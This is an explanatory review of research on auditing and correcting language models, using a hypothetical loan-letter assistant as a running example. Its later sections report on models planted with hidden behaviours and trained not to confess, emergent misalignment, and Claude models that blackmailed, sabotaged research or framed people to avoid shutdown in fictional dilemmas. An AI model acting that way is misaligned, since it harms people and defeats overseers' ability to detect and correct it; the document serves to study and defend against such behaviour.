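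This schema can help. A human loan officer might show either (a) or (b), and an auditor who has met prejudice against self-employed people will think of (b) quickly. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so some human patterns probably carry over, though traits that go together in people may not go together in models. An auditor who relies on the schema is more likely to miss an error with no human counterpart, such as a reaction to the word "invoice".

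The schema may also suit more capable models better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers a model's "beliefs" from some of its outputs and uses them to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation when the subject or the type of instruction was new. They were much less accurate for weaker models, so it is more reasonable to assume that a capable model's answers reflect one stable set of beliefs, as a person's would. However, these predictions came from a statistical method, and an auditor who has read four letters may do far worse.

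### Whether experience corrects these assumptions

One objection is that these assumptions belong to people who were new to AI. The studies did use old models. Kelly and colleagues used systems from before ChatGPT, Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5, and the strongest model in Vafa and colleagues' comparison was GPT-4. GPT-4o, the most recent, dates from 2024. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so the exact errors in people's expectations have surely changed. He and colleagues say newer models may come closer to what people expect, but they think self-projection will last longer, because people who would make different choices themselves will make different predictions about the same AI, however good it is.

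Evidence is mixed on whether experience corrects people's assumptions, but most of it suggests that they adjust slowly and only in part. Before seeing any scores, workers in Kelly and colleagues' study expected an AI teammate to beat them by 3 questions out of 12 and a human teammate to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed them little. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI teammates about 0.6 questions above equally accurate human teammates.

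Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more practice. In August 2024, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to a human or an AI, and after each one saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan and typed out its sample answers like a chatbot. For the other 58, it was just a "black box". At the end, 55% of the Morgan group chose the best policy and 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 73% and 15% of the black-box group.

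So most people did learn, and they learned better when the AI seemed less like a person. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box again made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the later group because they thought many of the earlier participants had misjudged which problems humans found hard.

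Everyday use may teach people even less. He and colleagues found that participants who used generative AI at least two days a week predicted its choices no more accurately than the rest, and projected their own choices onto it about as much. This comparison cannot show how one person's predictions would change over time. But ordinary use seldom gives people the feedback they would need, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a bet does not see what it would advise if asked a thousand times. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that people who never use an AI for some task never find out if they were wrong to avoid it. Similarly, an auditor who never submits the easy applications won't find out if it was a mistake to leave them out.

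None of these experiments tested professional auditors, who may well learn more from their work. But *Position* argues that AI experts also tend to see human qualities in AI systems. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers who see a language model answer as people do can come to expect it to generalise as people do too. The paper adds that researchers have had years to develop a sense of why human answers go wrong and will need a different one for models.

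In He and colleagues' experiment, the software detected 11% of participants copying text from the page, and these people predicted the AI's choices with errors about 15% smaller than everyone else's. Some of them may have pasted the problems into a chatbot to see what it would choose. That would have been cheating in the experiment, but an auditor can do the same by submitting the application about the sister's bakery instead of guessing what the assistant would write.

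## What comparison tools and worked examples do for auditors

An auditor who submits hundreds of test applications soon has more letters than anyone can compare from memory. Several research teams have built software that groups similar outputs, lines them up, or shows auditors what others have found. If auditors learn by comparison, as the third premise implies, this software should help them find the model's real pattern more often. To test this, a study has to give auditors more help with comparison in some conditions than in others, then check their conclusions against what the model does.

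### Grouping a model's mistakes

A slice is a set of cases that people can describe in a few words, such as photos of stop signs in snow, and on which a model does worse than usual. Slice discovery algorithms search for slices by grouping similar cases on which the model makes many errors. The algorithms don't label the groups, so a person has to work out what the cases in each group have in common, which is very close to schema induction.

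In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of where a model fails are true. They trained an image model to recognise everyday objects and examined its errors on photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 photos, with the model's mistakes marked. Some sets came from two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the others were random samples of mistakes, but the students did not know which were which. For each set, they described a kind of photo on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photos that fitted.

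This produced 180 hypotheses. To check each one, the researchers searched their test photos for up to 40 that matched the description, and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on typical photos of the same object. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photos. They found enough photos to check 136 of the hypotheses, and 51% of those were correct.

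| Source of the photos | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant, but it is still good evidence that people find real patterns more often when similar cases are already grouped for them.

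But a set that was easy to align did not reliably give a true schema. The students found PlaneSpot's sets about as easy to describe as Domino's, and their descriptions matched as many photos, but fewer of the PlaneSpot descriptions were correct (though this gap could be chance). Across both algorithms, the number of photos that matched a description barely correlated (0.08) with how much worse the model did on photos matching that description. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' sets.

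Students also drew different schemas from the same photos. Three students saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' sets. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this disagreement to collect rival hypotheses, which would help an auditor who has thought of only one.

### Why a well-fitting description can be wrong

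Johnson and colleagues think the students went wrong partly because of what the algorithms search for. An algorithm that searches for many errors may pick out the photos in a group that the model got wrong, even if the model does well on the rest.

The same thing could happen with the loan letters. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the assistant discourages 200 of them (20%). Sixty of the applicants want to buy a van, and the assistant discourages 12 of these, also 20%, so wanting a van makes no difference to whether it discourages someone. An algorithm that groups similar discouraging letters might still show the auditor those 12 together. "People who want a van" would then fit every letter on the screen. The auditor could see that the van is irrelevant only from the 48 encouraging letters to people who wanted one, which the algorithm has left out.

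All 12 letters concern a van only because the algorithm looked for similar letters, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 drawn at random from all the discouraging letters.

Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking a hypothesis retrieve more examples like the ones that suggested it. They propose retrieving "counter-evidence", examples that contradict the hypothesis. For the van hypothesis, the software would look for encouraging letters to people who wanted a van. An encouraging letter that was otherwise much like a discouraging one could serve as a near miss. Several students had asked to see more photos, and one wanted to retrieve others to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". The researchers expect counter-evidence to reduce confirmation bias, but they did not test this, and people who see contrary evidence often explain it away.

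The result of a check can also depend on how the auditor finds the cases. Johnson and colleagues tried two ways of searching for photos that matched five descriptions. Among the photos that did match, the model recognised the object in 47% of those from one search and 30% of those from the other. An auditor who checks a hypothesis on the first cases a search returns may therefore get the wrong answer.

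### Lining up many outputs

People can take in 20 photos almost at a glance, but reading 20 letters takes much longer, and differences between them are easy to miss. Gero and colleagues designed a display for comparing tens or hundreds of a language model's outputs. They first interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on such models. All eight read outputs by hand, in one case a thousand at a time, and many pasted them into spreadsheets to do it.

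The display matches sentences from different outputs that use similar words and come at a similar point in the text. It then either gives each group of matching sentences its own colour or prints them one below another, with repeated words in grey. An auditor can see how a sentence varies from one output to another (an alignable difference, in Gentner's terms) and spot a sentence that has no counterpart (a non-alignable difference).

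Gero and colleagues had 24 graduate students use both the display and a plain list of outputs. One task was to choose and edit one of nine versions of an email. The display made no measurable difference to how long this took or how willing the students were to send the result. Nine emails are few enough to read in full. The other task was to compare 25 answers from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4 and list as many differences between the two models as possible in ten minutes. The students listed more with the display than with the plain list.

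The students also worked longer with the display (9.7 minutes versus 8.8), and those who worked longer tended to find more differences. Extra effort may therefore explain part of the gain, as it may have for Catrambone and Holyoak's students who compared two stories. More importantly, the researchers counted the differences students found but did not check whether they would hold for new answers from the same models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that alignment helps people notice differences, but it cannot show that alignment helps them find a model's real pattern.

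Gero and colleagues also watched people use the display in their own work. Writers and someone studying how models treat historical events saw the same phrases recurring in answers that should have had less in common. Another participant, who wanted to build her prompt into a web application, learned that it failed once in 50 attempts. But the display found no matches among poems and stories that varied too much, and in other cases it matched so many sentences that the groups were hard to tell apart. A participant working on trademark disputes felt she could not judge sentences without seeing the rest of the text.

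The display matches sentences by their words and position and ignores the role each one plays. Its similarity score counts the words in each sentence that also appear in the other, then divides by the total number of words in both. Suppose the florist's letter includes "Your takings are low and vary with the season", and the translator's includes "Your fees are low and arrive irregularly". These sentences have nine and seven words and share four, so the score is (4 + 4) / (9 + 7), or 0.5. If both letters open with the same line of thanks, it scores 1. The highest score would then go to the part of the letters that matters least on Gentner's account, and the auditor would have to work out which matches are important.

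Matching by words may still have an advantage. Gero and colleagues saw a need for a feature that highlights words distinctive of a whole set of texts, not just of one text. An auditor could use such a feature to compare the applications that led to discouraging letters with those that led to encouraging ones, which might reveal a stray trigger such as the word "invoice".

*AbstractExplorer* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a display for reading many scientific abstracts, came closer to structural alignment. According to *Open Response Explorer* (2026), it highlights the role each sentence plays and orders and aligns the texts by their structure. An experiment with 24 people found that these features worked best together. But people wrote those abstracts, which tend to follow a common plan. The readers were also getting to know a collection of papers, which is easier than inferring what rule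 a model follows.

### Examples of earlier findings

Some auditors don't know what to look for, so they need help before they have anything to compare. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary users audit an image generator. Users can enter two prompts and see the results side by side. They can also open worked examples from expert audits, which show prompts and images with an explanation of why the result could be harmful. Each example ends with a suggestion that users think of prompts that could similarly harm them or people they care about.

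Forty-five students used the software for 40 minutes to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion and submitted 164 reports. They spent about 83% of their time on the page for comparing prompts, and 74% of their reports involved a comparison. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until seeing them next to the much better-quality images for "Indian people". Another noticed some harms only when looking back over earlier prompts.

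Structural alignment predicts both experiences, but every student had these features, so the study can't show how much they would have missed without them.

Students said that the worked examples helped them get started and gave them new directions to explore. Those who viewed more examples also submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (correlation 0.77). Deng and colleagues conclude that the examples helped make the audits deeper and broader. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without examples, and keen students may simply have read more examples and written more reports.

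Some of the reports were also close variations on the examples. One student saw an example comparing "professional hairstyles" with "unprofessional hairstyles" and immediately reported on "professional head-shots" and "unprofessional head-shots". Such a report may well describe a real bias, but it takes few attempts to produce, so copying an example can raise the number of reports per prompt without teaching auditors much.

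The reports covered a fairly narrow range of topics, even though a chart showed students what others had already examined. Twelve of the 45 students said the chart nudged them towards neglected topics. Still, 37% of the labels used for affected groups were about race and 32% were about gender, and no report combined, for example, income with age.

The experiments with one story and with two suggest that comparing examples would reduce copying. The software showed three examples at a time from a stock of 50, but students could open just one and never had to describe what several had in common. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) applies the idea of comparison to writing, with a version of the display for scientific summaries that shows many examples in parallel and disables copying and pasting, so that writers generalise from the examples instead of fixating on one.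 Deng and colleagues could test this by having some students compare two unlike examples before they start.

Eighty-four online workers judged whether the reports were clear and reasonable. On average, about 80% of those who judged a report could understand why the student found the images harmful. Developers can use these judgments to see which reports make sense to other people, but not whether the generator would show the same bias again. With only a handful of images per prompt, a difference between two prompts may be due to chance.

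### When researchers know the right answer

Researchers can check an auditor's findings much more directly if they planted the pattern themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 documents written as if researchers had observed it in tests. All the models were then trained not to confess, and half had a stronger version of this training that also penalised confessions.

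This training made a large difference. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor found the behaviour in 51% of its attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and in 22% of its attempts on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

The three tools that helped most could each try up to 100 varied prompts at a time, written by another model. One of them gave the audited model the beginning of a text and let it write the rest, outside a conversation format. For models trained on documents, this tool raised the auditor's success rate above 80%. But those documents described the models' own behaviour, so the continuations may have come close to stating it, letting the auditor read the schema almost directly instead of inferring it from examples. The loan assistant was trained on letters that never state a rule,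 so it is more like the models trained on conversations. When those models had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the auditor less successful.

The varied prompts seem to have mattered. When the auditor had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with conversation alone. This fits Marton's variation theory, but the tools also produced far more outputs and did work that the auditor tended to neglect. For example, when the auditor had to write its own text beginnings for the model to complete, it didn't write any in two-thirds of its attempts. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

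In one case, comparing examples helped the auditor in the way the schema account predicts. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. Another tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, and in many of these the supposed user claimed to work at Anthropic. This suggested which feature to vary, so the auditor tried messages from people at different AI companies and saw that the feedback changed. With the weaker training against confessing, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts for the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 for the one trained on conversations.

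AI auditors can also rely too heavily on findings from other people or machines. In one condition, the auditor could read summaries of 50 conversations that a separate auditing program, Petri, had held with the model. Its overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. It became better at noticing that a model agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but worse at noticing strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). In attempts where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise did. In half of these attempts, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The students who submitted variations on the worked examples did something similar. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise reports that AI auditors of coding systems can reach different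 results depending on the background materials they are given.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest models are now much more capable, so the success rates are probably out of date. The difference between the two kinds of training may last longer, because it depends on what a model's outputs reveal as well as how well the auditor reasons.

### Evidence for the schema account

These four studies provide different amounts of support for the third premise:

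| Study | What differed between conditions | How the researchers checked the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Whether an algorithm had grouped the photos | Measured the model's accuracy on matching photos |
| Gero and colleagues | Whether the display aligned the outputs | Counted the differences people listed |
| Deng and colleagues | Nothing, since all students had the same software | Had other people judge the reports |
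| Sheshadri and colleagues | Which tools an AI auditor had | Compared its answers with the planted behaviour |

Only Johnson and colleagues both varied the help people had and checked whether they had found a real pattern. Their results support part of the schema account, because people did better when given groups of similar mistakes. But students in every condition compared 20 photos, so the study did not test whether comparing is better than not comparing. The students also wrote many descriptions that fit the photos well but were false, which suggests that people can abstract a schema quite competently and still be wrong about the model.

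Gero and colleagues give good evidence for a narrower claim, that aligned outputs help people notice differences. The students' experiences with side-by-side images fit the schema account, but they also fit a simpler one. Two sets of images are easier to compare when both are on screen than when people have to remember one of them, however they match the images.

A better test would give two groups the same letters from a model with a planted pattern, and the same amount of time. One group would read the letters one by one and take notes. The other would compare them in pairs and write down what each pair had in common. Both groups would then predict the model's letters to new applicants, including some just outside the planted pattern. If comparison helps, the second group should predict better, especially for the borderline applicants.

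### Checking a pattern against chance

Auditors usually consider many possible patterns, and the most striking one may be an accident. If an auditor compares how often the assistant discourages people with and without each of 50 irrelevant properties, a few of these properties will probably seem to matter. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a procedure called JANUS that checks for this. It was designed for wrong answers, but an auditor could apply it to discouraging letters like this:

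1. List yes/no properties of the applications, such as "self-employed" or "wants a van", before looking at which ones led to discouraging letters. Divide the applications into two halves.
2. In the first half, calculate how much more or less often the assistant discourages applicants with each property than those without it.
3. Shuffle the yes/no labels among the applications and calculate the difference again. A shuffled property is called a decoy, and any difference it shows is due to chance. Repeat this many times.
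4. Set a threshold that many real properties pass but few decoys do.
5. Check each property that passes on the second half of the applications. Report it only if the difference is in the same direction and still at least ten percentage points.

Suppose the auditor lists 20 properties and makes 200 decoys. Four of the properties and two of the decoys show a difference of at least 30 percentage points. Since 1% of the decoys show a difference that large, chance alone should produce about 0.2 such differences among the 20 properties. This is 5% of the four observed, within the 10% limit that Repantis and colleagues use.

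One test of JANUS used a language model that had to find codes in a set of linked tables. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved questions that needed a longer chain of lookups. The model got 65% of those questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the rest. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no patterns, although a slice discovery program found groups with high error rates, including one where the model got 93% of answers wrong. In a separate analysis of the benchmark containing that group, one property showed a difference of 36 percentage points in the first half of the data but only five in the second.

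When JANUS confirms nothing, it may have missed a real pattern. In simulations with samples of about the same size, it confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points before JANUS confirmed it 80% of the time. When there was no real pattern, it still reported one about 3% to 9% of the time. The shuffled properties had no advantage over standard statistical tests that shuffle the errors, so an auditor could just as well use one of those tests.

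None of these tests can show exactly where a pattern ends. Suppose the assistant discourages only group (a), the ten self-employed people on low incomes among the lender's 100 test applicants. It discourages ten of the 20 self-employed people and none of the other 80, a difference of 50 percentage points. It discourages ten of the 40 people who mention a business and none of the other 60, a difference of 25 points. With enough letters, "self-employed" and "mentions a business" would both pass, even though neither is the assistant's rule. To rule them out, the auditor would still need the applications from the self-employed high earner and the employee whose sister owns a bakery. JANUS could detect a reaction to the word "invoice" only if someone had put that word on the list.

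## Correcting a model with contrasting cases

Suppose the auditor has found that the assistant follows pattern (b) and discourages all self-employed people, when the lender wants it to discourage only those on low incomes. One repair is to fine-tune the assistant on applications like the florist's but with five times the takings, each paired with an encouraging letter. If a model narrows a schema much as a person does, as the fourth premise implies, a modest number of these pairs should be enough for the assistant to also encourage self-employed high earners who were not in its training data.

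### Edited examples in earlier models

Researchers were training models on contrasting cases before today's chatbots existed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people edit texts just enough to change the correct label. In one task, a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is "A woman is asleep on a bench" and the second is "A woman is resting", the second follows from the first. Changing the first to "A woman is jogging past a bench" makes the second contradict it.

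Models can do surprisingly well on this task by cheating. One that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 69% right, presumably because some words tend to go with some answers. After retraining on data that included edited pairs, it got only 44% right, so most of the shortcut had gone. Kaushik and colleagues also trained a model on both sentences, using different mixtures of data:

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
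|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 pairs, four-fifths of them edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

The first two rows use the same amount of data, so the gain of about 12 percentage points on edited pairs comes from the kind of example rather than the number. Training on 60 times as many ordinary pairs still gave slightly worse results on edited pairs. But people made the test edits in the same way as the training edits, so the model trained with edited pairs may partly have learned the editors' habits. It also did worse on ordinary pairs.

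In 2020, other researchers proposed contrast sets, which use small edits of this kind to test a model instead of training it. The loan auditor runs such a test by resubmitting the florist's application with higher takings.

Later work found that the choice of edits matters a great deal. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use a simple mathematical model to examine what happens when several features matter but the edits change only some of them. Suppose all the lender's pairs change a self-employed applicant's income and leave the type of work alone. Half the letters to self-employed people in these pairs are discouraging and half are encouraging, so the type of work doesn't predict which letter they get. An assistant trained mostly on such pairs could replace one overgeneralised pattern with another and discourage everyone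 on a low income, including salaried people. To avoid this, the lender also needs pairs that keep the income low and change the type of work. Joshi and He think incomplete edits may be common, because people who have to make small changes often rely on a few simple ones.

Small edits can also be too simple. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used software to write variations that resembled the original text but changed more of it and sounded more natural. In some settings, models trained on these variations told positive from negative opinions better than models trained on careful edits by people. Middle-school students learning about feedback also did best with less similar examples, though models and students may benefit from variety for different reasons.

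### How Mocha works

In these studies, the contrasting cases did not depend on what the model had learned so far. Mocha, the tool by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, instead builds each case around the model's current mistake. It works in a loop:

1. A person labels some texts. With restaurant reviews, for example, the labels might be "price", "service", "environment" and "products".
2. After every ten labels, the model writes rules that fit them. One rule for "products" might match any sentence with a word like "delicious" or "good". The person can read the rules and see which texts each one matches.
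3. A language model edits a text into new ones that still match the rule but seem to need a different label. "Breakfast was delicious" might become "Breakfast was good but overpriced", which is about price.
4. The screen shows the changed words in black and the unchanged words in grey. It also highlights the words that match the rule in colour, so the person can see what would mislead the model.
5. The person accepts or corrects the suggested label for each new text.
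6. The model retrains on all the labels and writes new rules.

The new texts are near misses for the model's current rule. They help the person see what the model has learned, and the person's labels then help correct the model. One participant used the texts to audit the model. If the edited texts still seemed to be about products, the participant suspected that the model had not learned what "products" meant.

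Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested Mocha with 18 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. Each used three versions for 25 minutes, labelling either reviews or passages from tales. The full version led to the most labels:

| Version | Average number of items labelled |
|---|---|
| Edited texts based on the model's rules, differences highlighted | 84.6 |
| The same kind of edited texts, no highlighting | 69.7 |
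| Edited texts made without the rules, no highlighting | 70.8 |

The method for making the texts, which came from Marton's variation theory, didn't make people faster on its own. They got faster only when highlighting was added, but highlighting needs closely matched texts, so the method may have helped indirectly. People felt they learned more about the data with the full version, but they did not find it easier to use or less tiring.

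One participant was teaching the model to recognise fearful passages and noticed that it treated the word "sister" as a sign of fear. The participant then labelled contrasting sentences that mentioned a sister but expressed other emotions, and the model eventually dropped the rule. Its new rules relied on words like "frighten", but also on "stand" and "small", which don't seem much better signs of fear than "sister". Reading the rules let the participant find the error without guessing it from the model's labels. Readable rules would also help an auditor looking for a reaction to the word "invoice".

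### Whether the contrast improved the model

Adding the labelled edits made the model more accurate for 16 of the 18 participants. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, rose from about 0.52 to 0.72. However, Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared a model trained on the original texts with one trained on the same texts plus the labelled edits, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of contrast from the possible benefit of having more labelled texts.

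The participants also changed their minds about which labels were right. One labelled a review as being about service, then added "products" after seeing the edited versions, because a business such as a doctor's office sells service as its product. Similarly, when the lender's staff write the correct letter for a florist whose income is high in summer and almost nothing in winter, they may find that they disagree about what counts as a low income.

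A companion simulation provides a better test of contrast. In *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, the same research group compared edits based on the model's rules with edits made without them, so that both conditions had generated texts. They took the labels for the original texts from existing datasets and had a language model check the edited ones. These are the F1 scores for the small language model BERT:

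| Texts | 10 labelled texts, edits with rules | 10 labelled texts, edits without rules | 170 labelled texts, edits with rules | 170 labelled texts, edits without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Messages expressing emotions | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Carefully chosen contrasts helped most when the model had very few examples, but by the end they were slightly or clearly worse than the simpler edits. The researchers suggest that the generated texts eventually repeat patterns already in the model's examples, and advise returning to real data then. GPT-4o, a larger model, was given the examples in its prompt instead of being retrained. It still did much better with the rule-based edits at 120 labelled texts, the most the researchers tried.

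The study also shows that checking edited texts against the model's old rule helped when there were few labels. When the software discarded only texts with obvious errors and texts whose label had not really changed, BERT scored 0.17 on reviews after ten labels. When it also discarded texts that no longer matched the old rule, BERT scored 0.38. This is what one would expect if near misses are especially useful, since a text that no longer matches the rule can't show that the rule is too broad. By 120 labels, the extra check made almost no difference (0.49 without it and 0.50 with it).

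Fine-tuning a large language model is much more like the late stage of this simulation than the early one. The loan assistant has already learned from billions of examples, even if few of them were about self-employed florists.

### Why large language models are harder to correct

The rule "sister means fear" was easy to correct partly because Mocha's model looks for rules that match the texts with a given label and exclude the others. Once enough happy and sad sentences mention a sister, the rule fails to exclude them, and the model replaces it.

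Fine-tuning a language model changes a very large number of connection strengths, usually by small amounts. Training on an encouraging letter to the florist makes similar letters more likely, but it doesn't force the assistant to give up any particular rule. The assistant could learn to encourage self-employed people on high incomes, or only florists, or anyone whose application looks like one of the corrections. Nobody can read its rules to see which of these it has learned.

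Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting the training examples that caused the pattern, which might seem simpler, often works surprisingly badly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini with several unwanted traits, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail people in an invented scenario. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher, and these two traits seemed to come largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different teacher removed the traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

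This is encouraging for correcting a model by example. Leaving out the staff letters that misled the assistant may do little, because the remaining letters can still contain a milder form of the same pattern. Writing better letters to the same applicants gives the assistant something different to learn. But a new teacher's answers differ from the old ones in many ways, and Engels and Nanda do not know which differences mattered. A third trait, expressing negative emotions, depended less on the teacher.

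### Removing a concept during training

Two other methods try to stop a model from learning an unwanted pattern in the first place, without changing the answers in the training data. The first is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A concept, such as "self-employed people are unreliable", may correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. If h is an activation and v is a list of length 1 that points in this direction, the method replaces h during training with

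h − (h · v)v

This subtracts the part of h that points along v. The assistant then has to learn to write the staff's letters without using the concept, and training can't strengthen the concept either. After training, the model runs without the subtraction. In practice the method may remove several directions at once.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others on nine training datasets. Each dataset showed a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, and one it should not, such as flattering the user. On average, other methods offered a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the results varied so much between datasets that the size of the difference is uncertain.

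Somebody also has to identify the direction to remove. If the auditor wrongly believes that the assistant is reacting to self-employment, the lender may remove that concept and leave the reaction to "invoice" untouched. Doing so might also damage the pattern the lender wants, since the assistant needs some idea of self-employment to follow (a).

### Inoculation prompting

The second method, inoculation prompting, works with ordinary instructions. In Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, the simplest experiment used answers to mathematics problems, all of them in Spanish and in capital letters. The researchers wanted a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. They did the following:

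1. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers as they were.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples.
3. They removed the instruction and tested the model on other kinds of questions. It almost never answered in Spanish, but still often used capitals.

When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already makes the unwanted trait likely. If a model has been told to speak Spanish, training it on Spanish answers does less to make it speak Spanish in general. However, the instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well.

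The same idea worked on emergent misalignment, a more serious problem in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other ways. Tan and colleagues trained models on code with hidden security flaws. When they added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, the models still wrote flawed code but rarely showed the wider misbehaviour afterwards. According to Riché and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own training.

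The instruction has to describe the unwanted trait. For the flawed code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that described writing code without mentioning the errors did not. Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), found that an instruction that brings out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tends to suppress it better afterwards. This lets developers compare many instructions before they start a training run. It also makes the method unreliable for behaviour the model refuses to show or can't yet show.

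For the lender, an instruction might be "You discourage all self-employed people, whatever they earn". It would help with pattern (b), but probably not if the real trigger were the word "invoice". Inoculation therefore depends on a successful audit, although a fairly general description of the trigger is sometimes enough. When Tan and colleagues trained models to misbehave only after a secret string of characters, an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" worked without naming the string. But the researchers knew the string existed, whereas an auditor may not know that there is a strange trigger.

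Riché and colleagues proposed a version that does not depend on instructions. They trained a small add-on to show the unwanted trait, attached it while the model learned from the real data, and then discarded it. This worked in three cases where an instruction could not bring out the trait, including a cipher that the model had not yet learned. But the lender would still need to know the pattern, because training the add-on would require letters that show it.

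### Training on cases and training on reasons

Anthropic has tried both correction by cases and broader kinds of training on its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to correct a failure seen in fictional dilemmas. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, would sometimes blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down.

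They first created thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 examples in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers under an instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these answers, which gave more of the assistant's reasons for acting well, lowered the rate to about 3%. With roughly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

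However, training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues point to a similar result in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained on dilemmas of this kind and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, so a company that looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

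Training on a different kind of case generalised more widely. In one dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them. Although the assistant faced no dilemma itself and had no action to take, this training reduced its misbehaviour on the test about as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also led to better results on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

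Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Few of these texts resembled the test, but training on a large set of them reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through further training.

These results cast doubt on the idea that a model generalises from a handful of corrections as a child does after hearing that the one that meows is a cat. But contrast could still be useful. The 10,000 examples all showed the assistant refusing to do something wrong. They did not pair each dilemma with a nearly identical one in which the same action would have been right, so they were not fully contrasting cases.

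The advantage of giving reasons is similar to the result with the college students, who learned most when they compared cases and then heard a lecture explaining them. Kutasov and colleagues also think that examples and principles work best together. However, the advice, documents and stories differed from the test-like cases in subject, style and quality as well as in giving reasons, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of this material worked so well.

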